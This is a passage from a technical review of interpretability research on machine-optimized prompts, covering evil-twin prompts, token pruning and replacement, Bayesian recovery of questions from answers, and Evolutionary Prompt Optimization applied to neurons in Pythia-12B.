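Melamed and colleagues also ran the search with a fluency penalty. The twins then contained fewer strange tokens, but many were still hard to read. The one for "How can cities become more eco-friendly?" begins "WHERE6 cantre city". The unpenalized twins matched the original prompts better in 70% of comparisons.

Each search drew its warm start separately from five GPT-4 suggestions, so the two did not always start from the same text. For the question about atomic weapons, the penalized search began at a divergence of 6.3 and ended at 0.7, while the unpenalized one began at 28.3 and ended at 4.4. Such differences should largely cancel out over 100 prompts, so a loss of fidelity remains the most likely explanation. The experiment provides little evidence about how informative fluent prompts are, because the penalty seldom produced any.

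### Pruning and replacing tokens

The twins look like a mixture of relevant words and junk. To test whether a model can ignore the junk, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words. This generally changed the model's behaviour more in the twins than in ordinary prompts, which suggests that nearly all the tokens in a twin contribute to its effect. But the placeholder is an unusual token, so inserting it may itself change the model's behaviour.

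Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tried a much wider range of replacements. They took fragments of Wikipedia sentences, averaging 39 tokens, and had Pythia-6.9B continue each one. They left out continuations that resembled the real text, because the model might have memorized it. They then used GCG to search for a 10-token prompt that produces exactly the same continuation. The October 2025 version of their paper analyses 208 matched sets, each with an ordinary prompt, a machine-made prompt and a continuation averaging eight tokens.

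They first pruned the machine-made prompts by repeatedly deleting a token whose removal left the continuation unchanged. They could remove at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts, and those prompts lost an average of 2.6 tokens. Averaged over all 208 prompts, pruning removed about 1.9 tokens in 10. The removed tokens were probably there because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic material made up 47% of the removed tokens and 24% of those that remained.

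Next, they put each of the 10,000 most common tokens from the Pile into each remaining position, one at a time. For 76.4% of the remaining tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The mean number of such substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, so some tokens have far more substitutes than most.

Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish four roles from these results, and two of their prompts illustrate them. One begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics", ends with an opening quotation mark, and makes the model write that a film is a mess but worth seeing. The other is "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", which makes the model write ", as if they were a single bird."

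| Role | Result of the tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Deleting or replacing it nearly always changes the continuation | the quotation mark; "collectively" |
| Prunable token | Deleting it changes nothing | "proper", "SP" and "184" |
| Filler | The prompt needs a token there, but many unrelated ones will do | "Several", which "Accordingly" can replace |
| Keyword | Only a few tokens can replace it, usually related ones | "feather", which determines the kind of group |

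The last token of a prompt usually leads naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of adjacent tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

Keywords have substitutes such as "Iran" for "Tehran" and "Irish" for "Ireland". Changing a keyword can also alter the output predictably. Replacing "feather" with "bands" turned the "single bird" into a "single band", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a city's location from Arizona to Canada. Such cases are uncommon, since only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In those cases, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

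The four roles also leave out the effect of token order. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token except the last, the new continuations had an average overlap score of 0.06 with the originals, where 1 means identical. A prompt is therefore more than a set of keywords plus a final token. Some neighbouring tokens may have to stay together because they are pieces of one word.

The results on five other models were similar, except for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one trained to follow instructions. On that model, pruning shortened only 27% of 104 prompts and removed 0.4 tokens on average. Machine-made prompts for the kind of model most people use may therefore contain far fewer dispensable tokens.

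Ordinary prompts responded to these tests in much the same way. Pruning removed 61% of their tokens without changing the continuation, often turning good sentences into telegraphic fragments, and the last token mattered even more than in the machine-made prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the four roles reflect how models process text in general. The ordinary prompts were about four times as long, so you would expect more of their text to be dispensable. But 95% of them also lost tokens from the last ten, which length explains less convincingly.

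### Whether people can spot the important tokens

The study's four main contributors also labelled tokens by hand as important or unimportant for the continuation. Tokens they considered important had a median of 2 equivalents. For the others, the median was 15 in the paper's text and 35 in its detailed table. Either figure suggests that a person can often tell which parts of the gibberish matter. In a sample of about 50 tokens, all four people agreed on 63% and at least three agreed on 90%, compared with 12.5% and 62.5% if each had labelled by coin flip.

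However, they saw the continuation before they labelled the tokens. Anyone who knows that the output mentions a bird will pick out "feather". Someone trying to interpret an unknown SAE feature doesn't have the answer beforehand. A better test would hide the continuation and ask people who had no part in the study to choose it from several options.

### Evidence for separate pathways

Before these pruning tests, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had concluded that models process machine-made prompts along a distinct internal pathway. They asked two small OPT models factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to, using ordinary phrases, five-token strings from AutoPrompt, and optimized vectors that correspond to no tokens. In the larger model, the AutoPrompt strings produced the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary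 phrases.

Kervadec and colleagues then compared which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. They also identified the words that most activate the units typical of each kind. For ordinary prompts in the smaller model, these were mainly well-formed words, including many that signal grammar. For AutoPrompt strings, they were often programming terms and punctuation.

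The overlap may be low partly because the prompts contain different tokens. Prompts of the same kind were also more similar as inputs, and among these prompts, more similar inputs activated more similar units. The description of typical units for AutoPrompt strings is based on only four units in each model. In the larger model, the overlap tended to be higher, and the words associated with AutoPrompt strings included more regular vocabulary.

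In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models write a given sentence, such as one about a street in Minneapolis. They found meaning in these gibberish prompts. They also found that, on a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, Llama 2's gibberish prompts formed a cluster apart from both readable prompts and random strings. Vicuna's lay between the readable prompts and the random strings.

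The map is weak evidence for a separate pathway. Every readable prompt consisted of the same instruction to repeat a sentence, followed by the sentence, and this shared format alone could make them cluster.

The tokens themselves are clearer evidence of meaning. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appeared in the target sentences. Prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search apparently selected these words because naming a source makes text in that source's style more likely. Only about two tokens per prompt came from the target sentence, and the number of such tokens did not predict success.

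These prompts were fragile. Removing one token at random made over 70% of them fail. This is consistent with the finding that 73.2% of prompts can be shortened. If roughly two tokens in ten are dispensable, a prompt can be shortened, but a random deletion should still break it about 80% of the time.

### What the separation means

Two prompts can produce different activations without relying on different mechanisms. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested this with evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy using only a few entries of a model's activations. If the twins depended on a separate pathway, setting those entries to zero should change the model's predictions more for twins than for ordinary prompts. In most layers, it changed them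 about equally for both.

The same study found that, in instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. Geirhos and colleagues found a comparable late convergence between synthetic images and photographs. The late convergence is unsurprising, because the search selected twins for their matching output. The early similarity may also be less meaningful than it seems, because the study took its measurements at the last token, and in some pairs both prompts end in the same punctuation mark.

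The divergence in the middle layers is evidence that the model does not simply translate a twin into its original on reading it. But the results of zeroing the activations are evidence against a pathway reserved for gibberish. Most likely, unusual tokens lead the model through unusual intermediate states, using much of the machinery it uses for ordinary text.

### Recovering meaning from scrambled words

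Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that models filter out the noise in unreadable text and work out how the relevant words fit together. They searched for unreadable versions of short texts that two 7-billion-parameter models could turn back into the originals. They then gave these versions to five other models, along with readable questions about the content.

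| Text given to the five models | Accuracy on invented facts | Accuracy on easy arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable version | 80% | 54% |
| Original words shuffled, with special characters inserted | 54% | 27% |

The facts were about companies and people that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The search started from the shuffled text in the last row, so it must have added something useful beyond the words already there.

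To test for filtering, Duan and colleagues deleted each token and measured how much the model's final activations changed. Tokens that also occur in the original text mostly had larger effects than the added ones. The activations for an unreadable text also moved closer to those for the original once the model processed the relevant words of the question. This suggests that the question helps the model organize the fragments.

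In another comparison, the researchers kept only the 70% of tokens ranked most important in each original arithmetic problem. Accuracy on four models was 12% to 25%, compared with 41% to 75% for the unreadable versions. This doesn't necessarily rule out the idea that keywords alone explain the effect, because shortening a problem can remove information needed to solve it. In the paper's example, about the arms of several starfish, the shortened problem has lost one of its three numbers, so neither a model nor a person could be expected to solve it.

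A more serious limitation is that the unreadable versions retain many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search and its starting point, the results were much worse. Their experiments therefore show mainly that models can recover meaning from scrambled ordinary words, which is less surprising than recovering it from strings without such words.

They also trained models on a set of 1,000 instructions and answers after making only the instructions unreadable. In head-to-head comparisons with versions trained on readable instructions, three of these models won an average of 49.7% of the time, where 50% would mean equal performance.

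Much of this could come from the answers. On a broader benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 0.547 after training with unreadable instructions, 0.557 with readable ones and 0.516 with none. The corresponding scores for Llama 3 70B were 0.748, 0.760 and 0.631. Its larger gain over training with no instructions is stronger evidence, and the model evidently learned something from the unreadable ones. Unreadable instructions did not come as close to readable ones in training on arithmetic problems, possibly because the problems were too long for the search to find good unreadable versions.

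### What ablation recovers, and at what cost

Removing or replacing parts of an unreadable prompt, called ablation, can recover much of what the prompt is about. In the film example, pruning leaves "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and a quotation mark, from which a reader could guess that a review will follow. Replacing a keyword also shows how specific its role is, which isn't visible in the text. If only "Iran" can replace "Tehran", the country matters, but where any surname works, the prompt just needs a name.

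Neither test explains why a particular arrangement works, and a token with a large effect isn't necessarily meaningful. In one of the 2025 twins, for a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, removing the final full stop had about six times the effect of removing any other token.

The result of pruning can also depend on the order in which tokens are deleted. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, pruned ordinary prompts to improve a model's performance, and different random orders produced final prompts that differed in content and accuracy. Neither human intuition nor standard methods for scoring token importance reliably predicted which tokens to remove. In one case, trimming an instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. A token can therefore survive pruning even if a reader would not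 consider it essential.

Pruning a 10-token prompt takes at most 54 runs of the model. Replacement takes about 81,000 runs per prompt, with about eight tokens left and 10,000 candidates for each, while the search that found the prompt tested at most 12,800 candidates. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, Rakotonirina and colleagues used about 600 GPU hours for the search and 1,500 for pruning, replacement and shuffling. Testing a neuron or an SAE feature would take less compute per run, because the model only has to process the prompt, not generate a continuation.

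A reader can form a hypothesis within seconds about what a fluent prompt's effect depends on. Testing that hypothesis requires the same ablations as for an unreadable prompt, because most tokens in the ordinary prompts were dispensable too.

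## Recovering a question from its answer with fluency as a prior

The evil-twin searches looked for a prompt that produces a given reply, a problem that usually has more than one solution. "1962" correctly answers many questions, and a model will also give it in response to many strings that aren't questions. In *BayesPrompt*, published in August 2026, Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that the searches return gibberish because the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the answer alone does not determine the question. A search based only on the answer does not favor questions that somebody might ask.

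*Was it Slander?* (2024) distinguishes exact inversion, which is finding the prompt that produced an output, from weak inversion, which is finding any prompt that makes the output at least as probable as the true prompt did. GCG suits weak inversion, whose solutions can be completely unlike the original question.

### Bayes' rule and the fluency penalty

GCG maximizes P(a | q), the probability that the model gives the answer a to the question q. Someone trying to recover the question wants P(q | a), the probability that q was the question, given the answer. Bayes' rule connects the two:

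P(q | a) = P(a | q) · P(q) / P(a)

P(q) is the prior, the probability of the question before anyone has seen the answer, and a language model can supply it. P(q | a) is called the posterior. P(a) is the same for every question, so the most probable question is the one that maximizes

ln P(a | q) + ln P(q)

The second term, like AutoDAN's readability term, is the fluency penalty in another form. Here the target quantity is ln P(a | q), and λ is the number of tokens in the question. Bayes' rule thus gives a reason for the penalty and sets its weight.

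In this invented example, the answer is "Canberra":

| Prompt | P(answer given prompt) | P(prompt) | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canb}} capital ;;Austral | 0.99 | 10⁻³⁰ | −0.01 − 69.08 = −69.09 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.90 | 10⁻⁹ | −0.11 − 20.72 = −20.83 |
| Name a city. | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | −6.91 − 16.12 = −23.03 |

The jumble scores highest on the first column alone. With the prior included, the plain question is about 10²¹ times as probable as the jumble and nine times as probable as "Name a city." Counting the prior twice, however, would put "Name a city." ahead of the plain question, −39.14 to −41.55, even though it contains almost no information about Canberra.

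Researchers don't always use the fixed weight. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used the same rule to generate images and got better results by tuning the weights of the prior and the target separately. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) defined much the same posterior over prompts a month before *BayesPrompt* and left the prior's weight at one. It searches for an instruction that explains several input-output pairs, and its objective has one likelihood term per pair but only one prior term, so the prior matters less as the number of pairs grows.

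### One best question or a sample of them

Nando Tezoh and colleagues draw questions at random from the posterior, so that each should turn up as often as its probability warrants, instead of looking for the single most probable question. Suppose the question about Australia's capital has 9% of the posterior for "Canberra", and thousands of other questions share the rest. A perfect optimizer would return the capital question every time. Twenty samples would include it about twice, and the other eighteen would show what else leads to the same answer. If nearly all of them mentioned Australia but only some mentioned a capital, a reader would learn that mentioning Australia matters more.

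Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) had already sampled prompts under a fluency constraint to find a range of effective ones for classification tasks.

Nobody can calculate the posterior directly, because P(a) is a sum over every possible question. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets around this by using only ratios, in which P(a) cancels. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *CGMH*, adapted it to sentences, and *BayesPrompt* uses the same kinds of move:

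1. Pick a random position in the current question q.
2. Propose a new question q′ by replacing the word there, inserting one or deleting it. Miao and colleagues gave each kind of move a probability of one third.
3. Compute the acceptance probability, A = min(1, [π(q′) · g(q | q′)] / [π(q) · g(q′ | q)]). Here π(q) is P(a | q) · P(q), and g is the probability of proposing a particular move.
4. Switch to q′ with probability A. Otherwise keep q, and repeat.

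If q′ has a quarter of q's posterior probability, and the move from q to q′ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, the chain accepts q′ 25% of the time. Accepting some less probable questions lets the chain leave a question that is more probable only than its immediate neighbours. Insertion and deletion let it reach any question, since it could delete every word and start again. After enough steps, it visits questions in proportion to their posterior probability.

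A search from a random start could take far too many steps, so Nando Tezoh and colleagues begin with a question from a reverse language model, which reads text from right to left and predicts each token from the ones after it. Given an answer, a reverse model can write a question that might have come before it. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models with 2 and 7 billion parameters in *LEDOM*. *PTP* (2026) reconstructs prompts with a reverse model alone.

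### Confidence, fluency and the starting point

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested their sampler on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 371 question-answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of Google search questions with short answers. They compared it with three optimizers that produce 10-token prompts: GCG; GCG-Reg, which adds the prior to GCG's objective; and GD-PEZ, which adjusts continuous vectors and rounds them to real tokens. For each prompt, they measured confidence, ln P(a | q), and fluency, ln P(q), and compared both with the values for the true question.

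GCG's prompts made the answers more probable than the true questions did, but their fluency was very low. GD-PEZ's prompts made the answers roughly as probable as the true questions did, but they were also unreadable. Sampled prompts came closest to natural fluency and made the answers slightly less probable than the true questions did. An AI judge chose the sampled question as the most plausible of the four for 329 of the 371 answers, and GD-PEZ came second with 23.

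The judge's result makes the sampler look better than it is. The sampler's chains started from the reverse model's questions, while the optimizers started from random tokens. The judge was also instructed to consider naturalness when rating plausibility, so a fluent question had an advantage even if it was no closer to the answer.

When the optimizers got the same warm start, all three produced more fluent text. The text from GCG and GD-PEZ was still far from natural, but GCG-Reg's fluency, which had barely overlapped with that of true questions, now overlapped substantially. Its confidence fell below that of the true questions. The sampler remained closer to the true questions in both fluency and confidence, though GCG-Reg was broadly comparable with the warm start.

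This complicates the explanation that gibberish results from an ill-posed problem. GCG-Reg's objective already included the prior, but from a random start the search returned strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", even though far better solutions existed under that objective. The fluency penalty in the evil-twin experiments seldom produced readable text either, perhaps for the same reason. The prior helps define a good question, but the search also needs to start near one or have a way to reach it.

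It is also unclear how far the sampler moved from its starting questions, since the chains accepted only about 2% of proposed changes. Nando Tezoh and colleagues consider the sampler well mixed because chains with forward proposals and chains with reverse proposals ended up in the same region. But both kinds of chain had a warm start, which could be enough to make them agree if they seldom moved.

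Other samplers are less faithful than they look. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for sampling a model's replies that show a rare behaviour, such as profanity, against exact samples from a billion labelled replies. No method was both efficient and faithful. Methods that needed little compute, such as adding an instruction, could produce the behaviour often, but the distribution of their replies stayed far from the true one.

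### How much of the question comes back

In two published examples, the sampled questions have the right subject but the wrong details. For the answer "Roger Federer", the true question was about Wimbledon singles titles, while a sampled one was about an award for the best men's tennis player. For "Sebastian Vettel", a sampled question was for the most professional racing driver of the century.

The sampler does worse when the answer is a date, recovering little more than the fact that it is one. For a true question about when Texas became part of the United States, it produced "when did the t book first be around". The model answered that sampled question with "around 1960", more than a century after Texas joined. When the answer was the year the Petrified Forest became a national park, the sampler produced a question about when a song came out.

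Bayes' rule explains the difference. Rearranged, it says

P(q | a) / P(q) = P(a | q) / P(a) ≤ 1 / P(a)

The left side is how much more probable a question becomes once we know the answer. Suppose the model answers "1962" to one question in 1,000. Knowing the answer can then make any question at most 1,000 times as probable, a gain of 6.9 nats. At 3.7 nats per token, which is typical of short passages in the Pile, a ten-token question has a total of 37 nats. The answer accounts for at most 6.9 of them, and the other 30 have to come from the prior. If the model answers "Roger Federer" to one question in a million, that answer can account for 13.8 nats, which may be enough to establish that the question is about tennis but not to identify the exact question.

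Unreadable prompts sometimes keep more of the subject than readable ones. One original question asks where the video game Metal Gear Solid 3 takes place (a Soviet jungle). GD-PEZ's jumble includes "Soviet" and "jungle", while the sampled question is "what of what world was set in what show?" But those two words come from the answer, and putting an answer into a prompt is an easy way to make a model repeat it, so the jumble doesn't recover the question.

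### Whose knowledge makes the prompt readable?

*BayesPrompt* faces the same objection that *Feature Visualization* raised about image searches with learned priors. The prior contributes knowledge of language whatever the answer is, so when the result makes sense, a reader may attribute all of its content to the target, though most of it may describe the prior. For example, the sampled question could lead a reader to conclude that Llama associates Federer with a particular award, which nobody would conclude from a jumble of words.

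The reverse model adds to the problem if it was trained on general text, because it predicts what usually comes before "Roger Federer" in documents, whichever model is under study. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) distinguishes inverting a specific model from inverting natural language in general. A recovered question could be fluent and sensible, and lead to the right answer, without revealing anything specific to Llama.

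One of the readable prompts in Zhou and Ou's results would mislead anyone who tried to infer the task from it. The task is to name the larger of two animals. Their search changed an instruction about two animals into one asking for the more significant of two numbers, and accuracy rose from 51% to 66%.

The main reply is that people use models on probable inputs. If Llama gives a certain answer in ordinary use, an ordinary question almost certainly prompted it, and a string that nobody would type doesn't help explain the answer. Similarly, Xun and colleagues want probable examples of rare behaviours because a deployed model receives many more inputs, and more varied ones, than its testers can try. On this view, the prior helps define what the researcher is looking for.

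That reply is good for predicting when a behaviour will occur, provided that P(q) reflects what users really type, which a general language model only approximates. It is much weaker for finding out what a model represents, because the frequency of a question is a fact about the people who ask it.

### Running the search without its target

A researcher can measure the prior's contribution by removing the target and running the same search again. For *BayesPrompt*, this means dropping P(a | q) and sampling from P(q) alone. Biologists who use the same kind of sampling check their priors this way. Drummond, Ho and colleagues (2006), in *Relaxed Phylogenetics and Dating with Confidence*, estimated when groups of marsupials diverged. They first ran the analysis without genetic data to see what dates their assumptions alone implied, then compared those dates with the ones they got from the full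 data.

Zhou and Ou include a limited version of this control. They compare their optimized prompts with 100 prompts drawn from the prior, and the optimized ones score better on the combined objective. Since the search optimized that objective, the comparison confirms that the search worked but doesn't show which words are due to the target.

Replacing the target can be more revealing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that translate brain recordings into sentences in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* On the usual benchmark, replacing the recordings with random noise made no statistically detectable difference. One system's word-overlap score was 39.1 with real recordings and 39.5 with noise, so its apparent success came from the language model.

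In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with language models that describe another model's activations. On a set of factual questions, one such method averaged 64% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model averaged 64% when it received only the original text.

Replacing the target can also show that it affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search that used an image generator trained on ImageNet as its prior. When the target was a classifier trained on places, the search produced ballrooms and jail cells, which were not in the generator's training data. Those subjects are very unlikely to have come from the prior alone.

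Rerunning *BayesPrompt* with a different answer but the same starting question would show which words in the recovered question depend on the answer. Keeping the answer and replacing Llama with another model would show whether the recovered questions depend on Llama. If people could match the questions to their answers but not to the models, the sampler would have recovered something about the answers but nothing people could recognize as specific to Llama.

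## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization on neurons in Pythia-12B

Bayes' rule determines the weight of the fluency penalty when the target quantity is the log-probability of an answer. It can't determine the weight for a neuron's activation, because an activation isn't a probability. Thompson and colleagues therefore designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to search with several weights at once, so that a reader can choose among the results afterwards. They tried it on output tokens, neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B.

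### Earlier attempts on neurons

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gave a model a weighted mixture of all the words in its vocabulary at each position, so that gradient ascent could change text as smoothly as it changes images. The search adjusts the weights in small steps, while a temperature setting gradually concentrates each mixture on one word. On 160 neurons of a small network trained on picture captions, it reached higher activations than corpus search. For one neuron, the best string in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48. The search reached 64 with "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary).

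Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same technique to BERT, a more complex language model that Google released in 2018, but it mostly failed. Each search started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, yet it didn't reliably recover the starting sentence's activation.

Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one sentence, "hands" would have activated the neuron more than any other word, but the search had reduced its weight to almost nothing while the mixture was still broad, and could not recover it. Words with similar vectors also had very different effects. One neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the nearest vectors, so small steps gave little guidance. EPO avoids mixtures by running the model only on real tokens.

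### How EPO works

EPO extends GCG. It keeps a population of eight prompts, one for each fluency weight λ. The weights run from 0.1 to 10, and each is about 1.9 times the one before. All the prompts have 12 tokens, which are random at the start. One step goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, f(t) − λ · H(t), and use it to shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
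2. Make 32 copies of each prompt and swap one random token in each copy for a token from the shortlist. This produces 256 candidates.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each of the eight weights, choose the candidate from the whole pool that scores highest at that weight.

Because all the slots draw on the same pool, an edit to one prompt can benefit another slot. For example, if a swap makes a lightly penalized prompt much more fluent, the new prompt can move into a slot with a heavier penalty. One candidate can also fill several slots. When Thompson and colleagues prohibited this, the search performed substantially worse.

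The search still gets stuck easily, so EPO restarts it every 30 steps by drawing a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeping the prompt that scores highest at that weight, and discarding the rest. Each restart makes the population worse at first, but it has usually improved at every level of fluency within about ten steps. A full run of 300 steps tests 76,800 candidates, which took about 200 seconds on one GPU. GCG is EPO with one slot and a weight of zero.

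The search produces a frontier between activation and fluency. A prompt is on the frontier if the search found no other prompt that was both more fluent and more activating. Thompson and colleagues measured fluency with Pythia-12B itself, but any model with the same vocabulary can be used, and they found that using larger models led to prompts that were easier to understand.

### Three prompts for "dog"

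The first target was an output, the prediction of "dog" as the next token. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The target quantity was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. A difference of 3.24 makes "dog" about 26 times as probable as the next most probable token (e^3.24), and a difference of −1.58 means another token is about five times as probable as "dog". The search had to reject any prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise it often repeated the word.

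The table compares three of the resulting prompts, and which one scores best depends on the weight λ. The last three columns give f(t) − λ · H(t), with the best score for each weight in bold.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | −2.01 | −5.86 | **−44.35** |
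| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.12 |
| canine reading Bh triv […] The | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | **3.64** | −5.22 | −93.82 |

Among these three, the unreadable prompt scores highest at weights below about 0.31, and the most fluent one scores highest at weights above about 4.6. Thompson and colleagues list four more prompts for "dog", and close variants of these would narrowly score highest at weights of 0.1 and 10.

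The most fluent prompt is the least informative about dogs. "Animaux" is French for animals, and the sentence could continue with a horse or a person as easily as with a dog. Dog isn't the model's top prediction. Changing the prompt's last word from "a" to "your" raises the logit difference to 0.97, while perplexity rises only to 91. The increase in logit difference probably reflects how often people write "your dog" and has little to do with the model's knowledge of dogs.

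Both of the other prompts contain "canine" and end in "The", after which a noun is likely. The middle one is the best single choice because it has less clutter and makes "dog" the top prediction. Comparing the two is more useful than reading either alone, because it shows which tokens remain when fluency matters less. "Is shown by" disappears, so it may have been there mainly for grammar. This inference needs checking, because prompts on the same frontier often share an ancestor, and a token can be left over from it without being necessary.

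Thompson and colleagues check individual tokens by trying 32 replacements at each position. If even the best replacement lowers the target quantity sharply, the exact token matters. If only some replacements lower it, the position can hold any of several tokens.

### The "example" neuron

The most thorough test used 60 runs from different random starts on neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases such as "for example". The table shows how some of the resulting prompts end.

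| End of the prompt | Kind | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| so for example | ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | stacked phrases | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| example f.ie. | stacked phrases | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| Exsample | misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| (For exampl, | misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| (so for example | among the strongest found | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example, | among the strongest found | 8.16 | 10.16 |

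The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple" and to "example" with a line break in the middle. These responses show that it tolerates errors, which a list of top passages might not reveal because a corpus would seldom contain such strings.

Thompson and colleagues interpret the stacked phrases as a sign that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and activates more when more than one is present. The table supports this only weakly. "So for example" is more fluent than "ie example, if" and activates the neuron more, and the two strongest prompts end in ordinary, correctly spelled phrases. They differ from the first row in their jumbled beginnings, such as "Longlowball in percent apart used number". Something in that jumble seems to add almost three units of activation, but a reader cannot tell what. Changing only the final phrase of a prompt would test the stacking explanation.

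The results also varied between runs. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. This variation matters because the neuron responds to several concepts. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5. A researcher who ran EPO once and got a prompt with an activation of 3 could easily have described the wrong concept, and nothing in the prompt would have revealed the error.

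One cause of the variation is that EPO, like GCG, changes one token at a time, so it can't switch to a better word when that requires replacing two tokens at once.

### Neurons with less clear results

EPO did not clarify what neuron 1000 in layer 3 represents, although it found higher activations than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6 with a cross-entropy of 4.3. The neuron responds mainly to the last few tokens of a prompt. Some of its strongest prompts contain words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", others contain list numbers such as "1:", and others contain the word "depending". Unlike the "example" neuron, it has several apparent meanings even at its highest activations.

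Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons. Requiring fluency reduced activation by widely different amounts. For a neuron in layer 17, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached 84% of the highest activation found. This prompt reads "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", while the most activating prompt overall is a jumble that names the television networks ABC and The CW. Together, the two prompts suggest television more clearly than either does alone. For a neuron in layer 2, the best fluent prompt reached only 39% of the highest activation.

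For a neuron in layer 12, prompts with perplexities from 57 to 14,559 all contain "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", which is most likely the beginning of "unscathed". For this neuron, the fluent and unreadable prompts give the same clue about what activates it.

### Corpus search on random directions

Results on a few individual neurons can't establish how well EPO works in general, so Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for text with a high projection onto each one. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile.

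Some directions are easier to activate than others, so they rescaled each projection a using the random prompts:

z = (a − μ_random) / σ_random

Here μ_random and σ_random are the mean and standard deviation of the random prompts' projections onto that direction. If these were 2 and 0.5, a prompt with a projection of 5 would have a z of 6.

EPO achieved the highest projections when cross-entropy was not limited. With EPO restricted to prompts below 6 nats, corpus search achieved slightly higher projections, although the two distributions were broadly similar. Accepting prompts with projections up to three standard deviations below the best brought EPO's cross-entropies close to those of ordinary text.

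The comparison slightly favours the corpus, because its passages did not have to meet the cross-entropy limit. If cross-entropies follow a bell curve, about 2% of 12-token passages in the Pile should exceed 6 nats, and unusual passages may be overrepresented among those with the strongest activations. EPO had also done better than corpus search on the "example" neuron, by 1 to 1.5 units at a cross-entropy of 4, even though that search covered 500 million tokens. But the EPO result combines 60 runs, and a typical run would have done worse.

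A test on a much newer model was less favourable to EPO. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, recorded Qwen3.6-27B's activations on passages from the web, then searched for other text that produced similar activations. They measured similarity by cosine after subtracting the model's average activation.

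| Method | Average similarity | Cross-entropy of the text |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.390 | 13.22 |
| EPO | 0.396 | 4.91 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 0.572 | not reported |

The first two rows cover 64 targets and the third covers 486, but EPO was still 0.166 behind corpus search when compared on the same targets. Each doubling of the corpus size added about 0.025 to the similarity.

EPO's text was far more predictable than GCG's and about as similar to the target, so the fluency penalty had little effect on similarity. The penalty can't explain why EPO did worse than the corpus, because GCG has no penalty and did no better. The search itself is a more likely cause.

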